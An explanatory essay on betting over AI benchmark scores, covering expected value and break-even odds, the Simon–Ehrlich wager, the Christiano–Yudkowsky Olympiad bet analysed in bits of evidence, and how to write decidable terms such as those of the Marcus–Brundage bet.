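# Betting on AI benchmarks to settle disagreements about AI progress

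## Bets on benchmark scores: what they are and why people make them

A benchmark bet is a wager on the score that an AI system will reach on a published test by some date. The people who make these bets usually disagree about how fast AI is advancing, and argument alone rarely settles the matter. Someone who expects rapid progress and someone who expects a slowdown can each see the same new model as evidence for their own view. If they agree beforehand on a test, a score and a deadline, one of them will have to concede that their prediction was wrong.

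### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, mathematical problems or practical work. In the benchmark MirrorCode, the model receives an existing program's documentation and a copy it can run, but not the source code, and has to write a program that behaves exactly like the original. The research organisation Epoch AI developed MirrorCode with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR is better known for the task horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

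In the terms used by the AI developer Anthropic, a task has defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a trial. Testers run several trials because a model's output varies from one run to the next. A grader, which is logic that may contain several checks, scores each attempt. In the simplest case the final score is the share of tasks passed, so a model that passes 130 tasks out of 200 scores 65%. Attempts are judged by the criteria as written, and Anthropic mentions one that failed them even though it had found a better solution for the user.

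A benchmark score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory, retries and prompts. A model with a code interpreter and five attempts may well outscore the same model with neither.

People betting on a benchmark score also have to specify who runs the test, because different testers can report different scores for the same model. Developers often test their own models and publish the results at launch, but the benchmark's owner or a third party may also run the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a third-party testing programme. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme doesn't let models see the test data in advance and begins with models that handle both images and text. Testers don't have to use the same harness or the same number of trials.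 In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its early 2026 request for comments on draft guidance, NIST described consistent practices in the field as only beginning to emerge.

### The parts of a bet

A bet consists of a claim, a measure, a threshold, a date, the stakes and a judge. The resolution criteria are the written rules that determine which side wins under each outcome.

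An offer from 2022 has most of these parts. The claim was Elon Musk's tweet that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the power and flexibility of human intelligence, would probably arrive by 2029. Gary Marcus, a scientist and a critic of such predictions, drafted a $100,000 bet against it. The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the money, and other supporters brought the pool to $500,000. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) published the terms in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. The measure was a set of five tests, including explaining the characters and conflicts in a film, working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language specification. The threshold was three of the five. They named no judge, though the writer Kevin Kelly had offered to host the bet on his website. Musk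 had not replied when the column was published.

None of the five tests was strictly a benchmark, because someone would have had to make judgments such as what makes a cook competent. A bet on a benchmark score leaves most of that judging to a grader that already exists when the bet is made. Its terms might read: "Yes wins if the benchmark's owner publishes a score of at least 80% for any model on or before 31 December 2027."

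Choosing the 80% figure is hard, even for specialists. Tom Adamczewski, the engineer behind MirrorCode, intended the benchmark to be very hard for AI systems. But models had mastered many of his early tasks by the time he described the project on Epoch AI's podcast, before the benchmark's release.

### From stakes to probabilities

Suppose one party risks an amount *a* to win an amount *b*, and puts the probability of winning at *p*. The expected gain is

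*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *a*

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). This is the break-even probability, the probability at which a bet at given stakes has zero expected gain.

In a bet with even stakes, Ana and Ben each put up $100 on whether a model will score at least 80% by the deadline, and Ana takes "yes". Her break-even probability is 100/200, or 50%. If she thinks "yes" is 70% likely, she expects to gain 0.7 × $100 − 0.3 × $100 = $40. Ben thinks "yes" is 40% likely, so he sees a 60% chance of winning and expects to gain $20. Both can expect to profit only because they disagree about how likely "yes" is.

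Now Ben asks for 3:1 odds, so Ana risks $300 against his $100. Her break-even probability rises to 300/400, or 75%. At 70% she would expect to lose $20 and should turn the bet down, whereas at 90% she would expect to gain $60. Ben needs only a 25% chance of winning, so he should accept whenever he thinks "yes" is less than 75% likely. Their break-even probabilities always add up to 100%, so the bet is attractive to both only if Ana's probability of "yes" is above her break-even point and Ben's is below it.

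This calculation treats a dollar lost as equal to a dollar won and assumes the loser pays. If the bet runs for several years, interest on the money also matters.

### Private bets, prediction markets and published forecasts

An observer of a private bet learns a bound on each party's belief. The economist Robin Hanson reads odds this way in *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), his case for scientific betting. He uses the example of Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and whose contemporaries dismissed it as impossible. If Wegener had been able to offer a token bet at 1–4 odds, Hanson writes, he would in effect have been claiming at least a 20% chance of vindication (1/(1 + 4)). The odds would not have shown whether he privately believed the chance was as high as 90%.

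In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so prices act as probabilities. In Hanson's example, a bank sells a pair of coupons for $10. One is worth $10 if it rains on Monday, and the other is worth $10 if it does not. The bank takes no risk, since exactly one coupon will pay. A buyer who doubts that it will rain keeps the second coupon and sells the first. If rain coupons trade at $3.20, the traders' temporary consensus is a 32% chance of rain. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% values the coupon at $5, so they have reason to buy it at $3.20, and such purchases push the price up. Unlike the terms of a private bet, which are fixed when the bet is made, the price keeps moving as news arrives. But the price does not represent any particular person's belief. A single trade shows only that the buyer thought the coupon was cheap, and where traders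 are few, a small order can move the price a long way.

A published forecast is a probability, or a range of dates, that somebody puts their name to without staking money. It is the most detailed of the three, because a forecaster can say 35% where a bettor shows only "less than 50%". It also carries the smallest penalty for being wrong, since a mistaken forecaster loses only some reputation, and only if somebody has kept track.

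A bet does not always show what the bettor believes. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, the economist Alex Tabarrok recalls two people who each made a bet with the writer Noah Smith and thought him an idiot for taking it. Because Smith had arranged the two bets so that he could not lose, neither showed what he believed. Tabarrok considers this unusual because most personal bets concern events on which no offsetting bet is available. Offsetting bets are more likely to be available on a popular benchmark with several open markets.

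### The case for betting

Hanson argues that academics gain more from telling a good story than from being right, because publications, grants and tenure depend on what other insiders think today. When a scientific question becomes political, he says, the media seek out the experts most prone to exaggeration, and the public loses sight of what the rest believe. He proposes a market for every disputed question, which he calls "idea futures". An author would word the possible answers to each question, and a judging organisation would choose between them at the end. Newspapers could then print the current odds on a theory much as they print share prices.

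Hanson points out that the idea has a long history. Around 1651, chemical physicians whom the medical schools had shut out challenged the established doctors to a trial, with 300 florins at stake. The two sides would divide several hundred poor patients with fevers and pleurisies by lot, treat half each and count the funerals. To make the wager, the challengers had to specify a measure, a method of assignment and a prize, and the result looks very much like a randomised trial. Hanson's own proposal was later tested too. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling can save science* (2015) recounts that economists at the Stockholm School of Economics set up a market on which psychology papers would fail to replicate, after one of them came across his paper.

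One objection is that betting suits horse races, which have a clear winner, better than it suits science. Hanson replies that every system of rewards needs some arbiter of quality, and that questions that are hard to settle for a bet are also hard for peer review. His reply is fair, but it does not help two people who have to write the terms of a bet now.

Tabarrok argues that betting discourages loose talk. His 2012 blog post *A bet is a tax on bullshit* was about Nate Silver, whose statistical model was then forecasting the US presidential election. Tabarrok wanted Silver to bet on his forecasts. He also proposed that a blind trust bet part of Silver's salary on a randomly chosen side and tell him which only after the election, so that Silver would have no side to favour when he set his probabilities. In *Bets and Beliefs*, Tabarrok explains that people who talk nonsense lose their bets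 more often, and that the prospect of paying reduces the amount of nonsense, as with other taxes. People also have to work out what they are claiming before they can agree on terms, so some of the benefit comes before anyone has won or lost.

Tyler Cowen, who writes the same blog, disagrees. He compares small personal bets to loyalty to a sports team: people make them to express themselves and for the pride of winning, and their careers, spending and use of time are better evidence of what they really think. Cowen also fears that a duty to bet would become a tax on ideas. Bryan Caplan, another economist, concedes part of this in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax*. He says the tax does fall on thinking out loud, but only for people who then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. Tabarrok replies that small bets do change what people say in practice. If he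 is right, the motive matters less than Cowen supposes, because even someone who bets for pride has to commit to a number and a date.

### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

The standard precedent for settling a large dispute with a small bet is the one the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon made in 1980. Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb*, believed that growing population and consumption would exhaust the world's resources. Simon believed that scarcity raises prices, which leads people to find new supplies and substitutes. He challenged Ehrlich to choose any raw materials he liked. Ehrlich and his colleagues John Harte and John Holdren chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the two sides made a notional purchase of $200 worth of each. If the basket cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich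 would.

The inflation-adjusted prices of all five metals fell. In October 1990, Simon received a cheque from Ehrlich for $576.07 in the post (Kestenbaum, 2014).

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill*, ran the same bet from every starting year between 1900 and 1998 to test whether the result proved Simon right about scarcity, as many commentators have believed. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 ten-year periods, with an average return of 12.8%. The decade the two men chose was among the fifteen worst for his side. *Better lucky than good* (2022) treats the wager as a financial trade and uses only what each man could have known in 1980. It also concludes that Ehrlich should win more often than not if he builds his basket carefully.

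Neighbouring ten-year periods share nine of their ten years, so the 99 periods amount to fewer than eleven separate decades. An earlier count by McClintick and Emmett, which Kiel and colleagues cite, found that Simon would have won in five of the twentieth century's ten decades and would also have won a bet over the whole century. The data suggest that the direction of metal prices over a single decade was close to a coin toss. They are hard to reconcile with the remark by Hanson (1995), in the journal version of *Could Gambling Save Science*, that almost anyone betting as Simon did in the previous two centuries would have won, but they do not show that Ehrlich was right about resources.

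Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), an essay written by a friend after Ehrlich's death, argues that the real dispute was not about metal prices but about goods with no market price, such as clean air and a stable climate. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon a second bet, on fifteen trends that included carbon dioxide levels, temperatures and the number of surviving species. Simon refused, arguing that these trends had too little to do with human welfare. Each man came to think that the other's preferred measure missed the point. The Yale historian Paul Sabin, whom Kestenbaum interviewed, wonders whether the bet did harm by helping to reduce environmental debate to its two extremes.

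A bet on a benchmark score can go wrong in the same ways, and in a few that metal traders never had to consider. It has to meet five requirements to be informative:

1. The parties' probabilities must differ enough for the result to count as evidence for one view over the other.
2. The terms must allow a judge to decide the bet either way.
3. The benchmark must track what the parties actually dispute.
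4. The bet must resolve early enough for the answer to be of use.
5. The companies whose models are under test must not be able to raise the score without the capability that it stands for.

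## How much a bet's outcome can tell an observer

How much an observer learns from a bet's outcome depends on how far apart the two bettors' probabilities were. Suppose Ana puts the chance that a model reaches a benchmark threshold at 51% and Ben puts it at 49%. They can bet at even stakes and one of them will win, but the result will hardly favour either view, because both gave it nearly the same probability.

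### Measuring evidence in bits

The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an outcome is on one party's view than on the other's. In the earlier example, Ana thought "yes" was 70% likely and Ben thought it was 40% likely, so a "yes" favours Ana by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75 to 1, and a "no" favours Ben by 0.6/0.3, or 2 to 1. An observer multiplies their previous odds by this ratio. After a "no", someone who had thought Ana and Ben equally likely to be right would put the chance that Ben is right at two in three.

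Likelihood ratios from independent bets multiply, so it is easier to add their logarithms. In base 2, the unit is the bit. One bit of evidence is a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1, two bits are 4 to 1, and three are 8 to 1. An observer who starts at even odds needs a ratio of 19 to 1, or about 4.2 bits, to reach 95% confidence in one party.

This calculation does not depend on the stakes. A bet at even stakes shows only which side of 50% each party is on, so the parties have to publish their probabilities as well as their terms.

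### The bet on an Olympiad gold medal

The best-documented example is a bet between Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. In November 2021 they debated at length, in writing, how AI progress would unfold. Christiano expected it to be fairly smooth and continuous, while Yudkowsky expected it to become choppier as systems approached and passed human ability.

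During the debate, somebody mentioned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Forecasters on Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025. Yudkowsky said his own probability was at least 16%.

Christiano first answered 4%. He then imagined how a very impressive theorem-proving program would have done in the previous ten contests. Gold looked unlikely in four of them, tough but possible in another four, and within reach in two. He had underestimated how often four solved problems were enough for gold. He raised his estimate for gold to 8% and kept 4% for solving the hardest problem in the contest.

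In February 2022, Christiano published his and Yudkowsky's predictions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky would win if, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's International Mathematical Olympiad took gold under the contest's time limits. The stake was what Christiano called epistemic credit, meaning how seriously people should take each man's views afterwards. The post named no sum of money.

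In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Both models scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet.

On the published figures, the gold medal is log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit of evidence for Yudkowsky. If no system had won gold by the deadline, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92/0.84) = 0.13 bit, which he rounded to an eighth. An observer who began with even odds would have moved to 67% for Yudkowsky after the gold medal, but only to 52% for Christiano without one.

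### What the bet could be expected to yield

One bit was the best case, and both men thought it improbable. To judge a bet before it resolves, one has to weight each outcome by its probability. If *p* is the right probability of "yes" and *q* is the rival's, the expected evidence for the right forecast is

*p* × log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) × log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, the bet could be expected to yield 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bit in his favour. If Christiano's 8% was right, it could be expected to yield 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bit in his. The same calculation for other pairs of forecasts gives the following, in bits:

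| Probabilities of "yes" | Evidence from "yes" | Evidence from "no" | Expected if the higher is right | Expected if the lower is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% and 16% | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 1% and 16% | 4.00 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 40% and 70% | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 33⅓% and 66⅔% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 30% and 70% | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10% and 90% | 3.17 | 3.17 | 2.54 | 2.54 |

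If two people put the probability of an event at one third and two thirds, their forecasts have the same 2 to 1 ratio for "yes" as in the Olympiad bet, but a "no" also provides a full bit of evidence. In the Olympiad bet, both men expected a "no", and that outcome would barely have favored one forecast over the other. Bets of that kind provide an average of 0.05 bit each, so an observer would need roughly 85 independent ones to expect to reach 95% confidence, compared with about nine if the forecasts were 30% and 70%.

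A bet on an improbable event can still be worth making if one party is bold enough. Had Christiano said 1%, a gold would have been worth four bits. Christiano saw the problem in 2022 and told readers he would have liked Yudkowsky to hold the more contrarian position and his own to be closer to 50%. He invited Yudkowsky to state a figure above 16%, to earn more if the result was gold, but Yudkowsky did not raise his figure. One reader gave 30%, citing only an intuition that the problem would prove easier than most people thought. By the same arithmetic, that reader gained 1.9 bits on Christiano.

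### How far an observer should move

Christiano originally wrote that someone who gave the two men equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a gold. A reader objected that this was far too strong, since neither man had put much effort into the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05 (0.07 bit). Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote. He explained that a factor of two (1 bit) is right if the hypotheses are the two men themselves and their forecasts are the only basis for comparing them. But he added that people already have other evidence about the two men, and that the bet compared only a few hours of each man's thinking, while people want to know whose model of AI is right.

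A person's forecast can differ from what their general view of AI implies. Suppose a careful forecaster with Yudkowsky's view would have said 12%, and one with Christiano's would have said 11%. A gold medal would then favour Yudkowsky's view by a ratio of 12 to 11, or 0.13 bits of evidence. The rest of the difference between the two published forecasts would come from how each man judged olympiad problems in particular.

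There is some evidence that this happened. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted a long comment on Manifold's play-money prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He wrote that his snap judgement had been that gold by 2025 was out of reach, and he attributed this to people's tendency to overestimate how hard tasks in their own field are for machines (he had competed at the Olympiad himself). He also mentioned adverse selection, since Yudkowsky had picked the claim of Christiano's that he disagreed with most. Christiano had revised the estimate within a week, without seeing any new AI progress, so he thought the revision had little to do with forecasting AI. He admitted that his tendency to overestimate the difficulty probably held his final figure down, though the larger reason for his position was that progress in mathematics had come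 in near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

Christiano had also said in advance how a gold would change his own beliefs. It would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump to very powerful AI, from 30% to perhaps 50%. These changes imply likelihood ratios of 2 and 2.3, so a gold would shift his beliefs about AI at least as much as, by the same arithmetic, it could shift an observer's beliefs about him. He also said that a surprise in theorem proving would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because theorem proving had attracted little investment and had no trend to extrapolate. Whether progress in crowded fields is continuous was much of what the two had been arguing about.

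He added that if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, he would update in the same direction, but by less. That is close to what happened. Under his rule, the hardest problem in 2025 was number 6, and neither model solved it. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem, so an observer can't calculate a likelihood ratio for Christiano's most confident prediction.

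### What the gold medal showed about AI

A bet's result can decide the winner without adding much to what people already knew about AI. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that this result added little, largely because of bad luck with the problems.

The argument relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on the MOHS scale. A typical exam has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. In 2025 the five problems that the models solved were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, which run from easy to medium. The one they didn't solve was rated 50, which Chen calls "brutal". Since 2000, only one other exam has had at least five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems have reached 50.

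Earlier systems had already solved problems harder than the easier five. In May 2025 Google reported that its Deep Think model had solved a US national olympiad problem rated 30. AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 contest. Even the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve the 2025 problem rated 25 when testers gave it four tries and had it choose among many drafts for each. The hardest problems the new models could solve therefore lay somewhere between medium and brutal, roughly where people already thought the limit was.

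Epoch AI also looked at the proofs. Problem 3, the hardest the models solved, can be solved by repeatedly trying the obvious step, and both models solved it that way. Problem 1 requires one spatial insight from a human, which Chen's solution states in a sentence, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra to reach the same point. Problem 6 required abstraction and creativity over a long solution, and neither model found even the correct final answer.

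The two models' reliability did impress Epoch AI. Each could submit only one solution per problem, and neither left a logical gap in five long written proofs. Computers cannot automatically check proofs written in ordinary language, so this suggested that models could be trained to be reliable where correct work is hard to verify.

The ratings are one coach's opinion, as Epoch AI acknowledges, but the argument depends only on a wide gap between problem 6 and the rest, and the models' results are consistent with one. The argument also exposes a weakness in the bet. On a typical exam paper, a system that solved every easy and medium problem but no hard one would finish with four solutions, which is enough for gold only in some years. The same models might have won gold in 2025 but silver under the conditions of 2024 or 2026. The outcome of a bet on whether a score crosses a threshold depends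 partly on this kind of luck, and it leaves out the detail that would help an observer allow for it.

I would not go as far as Epoch AI's title, though.

At one point before the 2025 contest, traders on Manifold put the chance of a gold at 45%, so people who followed the subject closely did not consider it certain. Some of their doubt came from not knowing how easy the problems would be, but the reliability that Epoch AI describes was probably news to many of them. The price also indicates how much of the bet's information had arrived early. At 45%, an observer who trusted the market already expected Yudkowsky to gain 0.45 × 1 − 0.55 × 0.13, or 0.38 bit.

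### Why the two found no better bet

Both men would have preferred to bet on a subject other than the Olympiad. Christiano wrote that they had also looked for claims Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a bet partly because Yudkowsky spread his probability widely over the near future. He did so because he thought the end point of AI development was easier to predict than the path to it, much as a physicist could have predicted that people would one day send a probe to the Moon without knowing the year. When another participant suggested lowering the threshold from gold to a rank that Yudkowsky would consider likely and Christiano would not, Yudkowsky replied that it would be very hard to find anything in the next five years that he put at 75% and Christiano at 25%.

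Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed more sharply about events late in AI development. Yudkowsky named several that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before AI ends the world, or someone spending $10 trillion on training one model. Christiano offered 25% on four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. But he conceded that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

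Other parts of the dispute had no resolution date. In another discussion between Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger raised the possibility of an undiscovered algorithm that could do science at a human level without enormous computing power. He said that whether one exists is a fact about the physical world. Until somebody finds one, the world may look the same whether or not it exists, and no benchmark score will support either side.

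Some critics concluded that Yudkowsky's view could not be tested. They argued that the view was useless if holding it did not change what a person expected to see next year. His defenders answered that he had offered a test, in which Christiano could list many concrete predictions of smooth progress and Yudkowsky would bet against the list as a whole. The critics replied that Yudkowsky would then be judging Christiano against a standard that only Yudkowsky knew.

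The defenders are right that such a test is possible. Suppose Christiano puts 90% on each of twenty predictions and Yudkowsky, who thinks the future is harder to predict, puts 70% on each. Each prediction would yield an expected 0.17 bits of evidence for Christiano if 90% is right, or 0.22 bits for Yudkowsky if 70% is right. Twenty independent predictions would yield 3.4 or 4.4 bits, far more than the Olympiad bet, though the real yield would be lower because predictions about AI tend to come true or fail together. The results could therefore count against Yudkowsky even though he is the less certain of the two. But the critics are right that he must put his 70% in writing, because otherwise nobody can calculate the ratio.

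If two views really imply the same probabilities for everything that happens before some late date, the likelihood ratio for every earlier event is 1. Until that date, neither view is refuted, and neither side can claim any event as support.

### Choosing questions by the information they carry

Christiano and Yudkowsky searched for a good question through conversation, and researchers have since tried to do it more systematically. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 domain experts and generalist forecasters who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. The institute asked the two camps to work together to find the questions their disagreement depended on.

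A companion project, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), assigned a number to each question. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term forecasts. They asked each person for their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then for events, at least 10% likely, that would greatly change that probability. They wrote 75 forecasting questions from the answers. Eight superforecasters gave each question a snap judgement of about a minute, and the researchers chose thirteen for a survey in which respondents were to spend about twenty minutes per question. Eleven experts answered random subsets of the thirteen.

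McCaslin and colleagues used a score called the value of information, which measures how far a person expects the answer to one question to shift their belief about another. The respondent gives a probability for the indicator, *c*, a probability for the ultimate question, *U*, and a probability for *U* if *c* happens. The value of information is the divergence between the new and old beliefs about *U*, averaged over the two possible answers to *c*. The researchers then divide it by the value of learning *U* itself, so 100% would mean that the indicator removes all uncertainty about *U*.

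Christiano gave enough figures to try this on the Olympiad bet. He put the probability of a gold at 8%, and the probability of transformative AI by 2040 at 25%, or 40% if there was a gold. To be consistent, he must lower his probability of transformative AI to 23.7% if there was no gold. The expected shift is about 0.007 bits, or 0.8% of the maximum.

That is low, but most of the popular questions about AI did worse in the study, where the ultimate question was extinction. McCaslin and colleagues compared the questions from their interviews with ten that had attracted the most participants on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters (*p* = .025, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in forty). For later questions the ratio was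 eleven but was not statistically significant. The best interview questions concerned harm, such as AI systems unintentionally causing more than a million deaths and the world failing to respond (6.34% of the maximum). The best popular question scored 0.28%, and questions about whether language models would play good chess or AI would make films scored 0.00%.

These results do not carry over directly to benchmark bets. A superforecaster who puts the risk of extinction at 0.25%, the group's average, may think that AI capability matters little to that risk and still learn a lot about how fast AI is improving from a chess result. The experts, whose average was 16.8%, learned more from capability questions. The question of whether machines would match human intelligence by 2040 scored 4.19% with them and 0.14% with the superforecasters. The samples are also tiny. One superforecaster accounted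 for most of the score for the top-rated 2030 question, which was about AI systems shutting many people out of voting, banking or travel. Respondents often gave conditional probabilities that contradicted their other answers until the survey prompted them to revise.

Two people planning a bet may find a related score, the value of discrimination, more useful. It is the disagreement between them now minus the disagreement they expect to have once they know the answer. It is negative if they expect the answer to increase their disagreement. A bet can have a high likelihood ratio and a low value of discrimination if the loser accepts the result but sees no reason to change their mind about the larger question. Nobody can calculate this score for the Olympiad bet, because only Christiano said how a gold would change his beliefs.

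The experts in the study had the same problem as Christiano and Yudkowsky. For them, questions resolving in 2050 or later scored an average of 5.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.63% for questions resolving by 2030 (*p* = .043). For the superforecasters, there was no clear difference. In August 2024, Metaculus opened ten of the questions to the public in *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series that closes in 2100.

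When a draft question's answer looked too certain either way, the question writers moved its threshold, a technique that suits benchmarks especially well. Suppose Ana and Ben, who gave 70% and 40% for a score of 80%, give 40% and 10% for a score of 90%. Raising the threshold to 90% increases the expected evidence from 0.27 to 0.45 bit if Ana is right, and from 0.28 to 0.33 bit if Ben is. Ana and Ben can compare every threshold this way in a few minutes, before they agree on anything else.

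## Terms that can be decided either way

However far apart two forecasts are, an observer learns nothing from the difference if nobody can tell afterwards which one came true. A bet is falsifiable if a neutral reader of its terms could say in advance who would win under each realistic outcome. The word comes from the philosophy of science, where a theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, and in a bet both sides' forecasts must meet that condition.

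People planning a bet can check whether its terms are ambiguous by showing them to someone with no stake in the result and asking about awkward cases. Suppose Ana and Ben bet on whether any model will score at least 80% on a benchmark by the end of 2027. They could ask who wins if a company reports 83% for its model but the benchmark's owner tests the same model and gets 78%, or if the owner takes the benchmark offline before the deadline. If the person can't answer from the terms, Ana and Ben need to make them more specific.

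Falsifiability is different from precision. The Simon–Ehrlich wager ended with a cheque for $576.07, but people still argue about whether metal prices were the right thing to measure. A bet can also be decidable without a number in its terms, like a bet on who wins an election.

Agreeing on a judge guarantees a verdict, but it doesn't make ambiguous terms clear. If a reader who knew all the facts still couldn't predict the verdict, the parties are betting on the judge's opinion, and the loser can blame the judge instead of reconsidering their views about AI progress.

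### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

In 2022, Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet on five tests. He later made a bet on a longer list with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who expected rapid progress and had recently left OpenAI after six years. On 30 December 2024, they set out ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI systems can perform at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage therefore breaks even if the probability that AI systems can perform at least eight is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%.

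The two men took the tasks from Marcus's earlier lists and left out physical ones, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on advances in hardware. An outsider could check parts of every remaining task today, but each also contains something that needs an opinion:

| Task | What an outsider could check | What needs an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film | Answers about plot and characters | Whether the system knows "when to laugh" |
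| 2. Understand a new novel | Answers about plot and characters | What would be clear to ordinary people |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries | Facts, against reliable sources | Whether they are as good as those in the *New York Times* |
| 4. Learn a new video game | Progress within a set number of hours | What "almost any" game and "the basics" cover |
| 5. Write legal briefs | Whether the cited cases exist | Whether the argument is cogent and persuasive |
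| 6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Length, and any bugs that testing exposes | How hard the program has to be |
| 7. Write books | How much humans helped | "Pulitzer-caliber" |
| 8. Write screenplays | How much humans helped | "Oscar-caliber" |
| 9. Make scientific discoveries | How much humans helped, and whether the finding holds up | "Nobel-caliber" |
| 10. Convert published proofs into symbolic form | Whether a proof-checking program accepts them | Whether the symbolic version means the same as the original |

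Tasks 1 to 6 and task 10 are nearly testable. For example, someone could buy fifty new novels, write questions about each and set a pass mark. But except for the proofs, the terms don't specify how many attempts a system gets or how many must succeed. A reader who commented on the post by Marcus and Brundage said this left the bet open to cherry-picking, because a system might produce one good legal brief by luck. The objection is serious, because a system that avoids invented cases in 30% of its briefs has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of writing at least one clean brief in ten attempts, but less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of writing ten clean ones.

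Another reader complained about the programming task. He pointed out that an operating system kernel is much harder to write than a blogging site, and that 10,000 lines in one language can express hundreds of times as much logic as 10,000 lines in another.

The bettors could repair these tasks by adding numbers, but "Pulitzer-caliber" is harder to fix. Actual prizes would be a poor substitute, since most books good enough to win a Pulitzer never do, and Nobel committees often wait decades to honour a discovery. One commenter suggested giving judges unfamiliar books and asking which ones an AI had written. An AI's book would pass if the judges placed it among the human prize-winners. This test would produce a countable result, but the bettors would have to agree on the number of readers and the pass mark. The same commenter thought a specialised system like AlphaFold, which predicts the structures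 of proteins, might manage the scientific task. But AlphaFold's human developers had just won a Nobel Prize, and two honest judges could easily disagree about whether such a case involves "little or no human involvement".

Any win for Brundage would depend on how these phrases are interpreted, because he needs eight tasks and only seven avoid them. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, noticed that Brundage can't win unless an AI produces a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery. If AI systems perform five of the other seven tasks, he needs all three prize-level tasks, and even if they perform all seven he still needs one. If they perform four or fewer, Marcus wins regardless of how the prize-level tasks are judged.

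### Discretion, feasibility and amendments

Marcus and Brundage left the difficult cases to a panel of judges, whom they would choose together. The judges may consult anyone, take months to decide and rule on whether the successful systems are general enough. This discretion solves some problems, because no list of terms could anticipate every difficult case. For example, when a reader asked about films with ambiguous endings, Marcus replied that he would accept an answer giving considerations in each direction.

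However, the terms did not name the judges or set the size of the panel. They also had no procedure for choosing judges if the bettors couldn't agree, so whoever expected to lose in 2028 would have a reason to reject every candidate.

The feasibility clause creates another difficulty, because a task counts if it was technically feasible by the deadline at a modest cost, even if nobody has done it. Marcus and Brundage suggest $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task as a modest cost. They didn't want a task to count as a failure merely because it had no commercial value and no company had tried it.

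That is a reasonable aim, but it makes failure hard to establish. Suppose that by the end of 2027 no AI has written a great screenplay. Brundage could argue that ten weeks and a million dollars would have produced one, and the lack of an example would not refute him. Testing all ten tasks up to the limit would require judges to spend $10 million on computing to settle a bet with $22,000 in donations at stake, so in practice they would have to guess. A clearer rule would give Brundage six months after the deadline to demonstrate each task, within the cost limit and using only models that existed in 2027. Any task he did not demonstrate would count as a failure.

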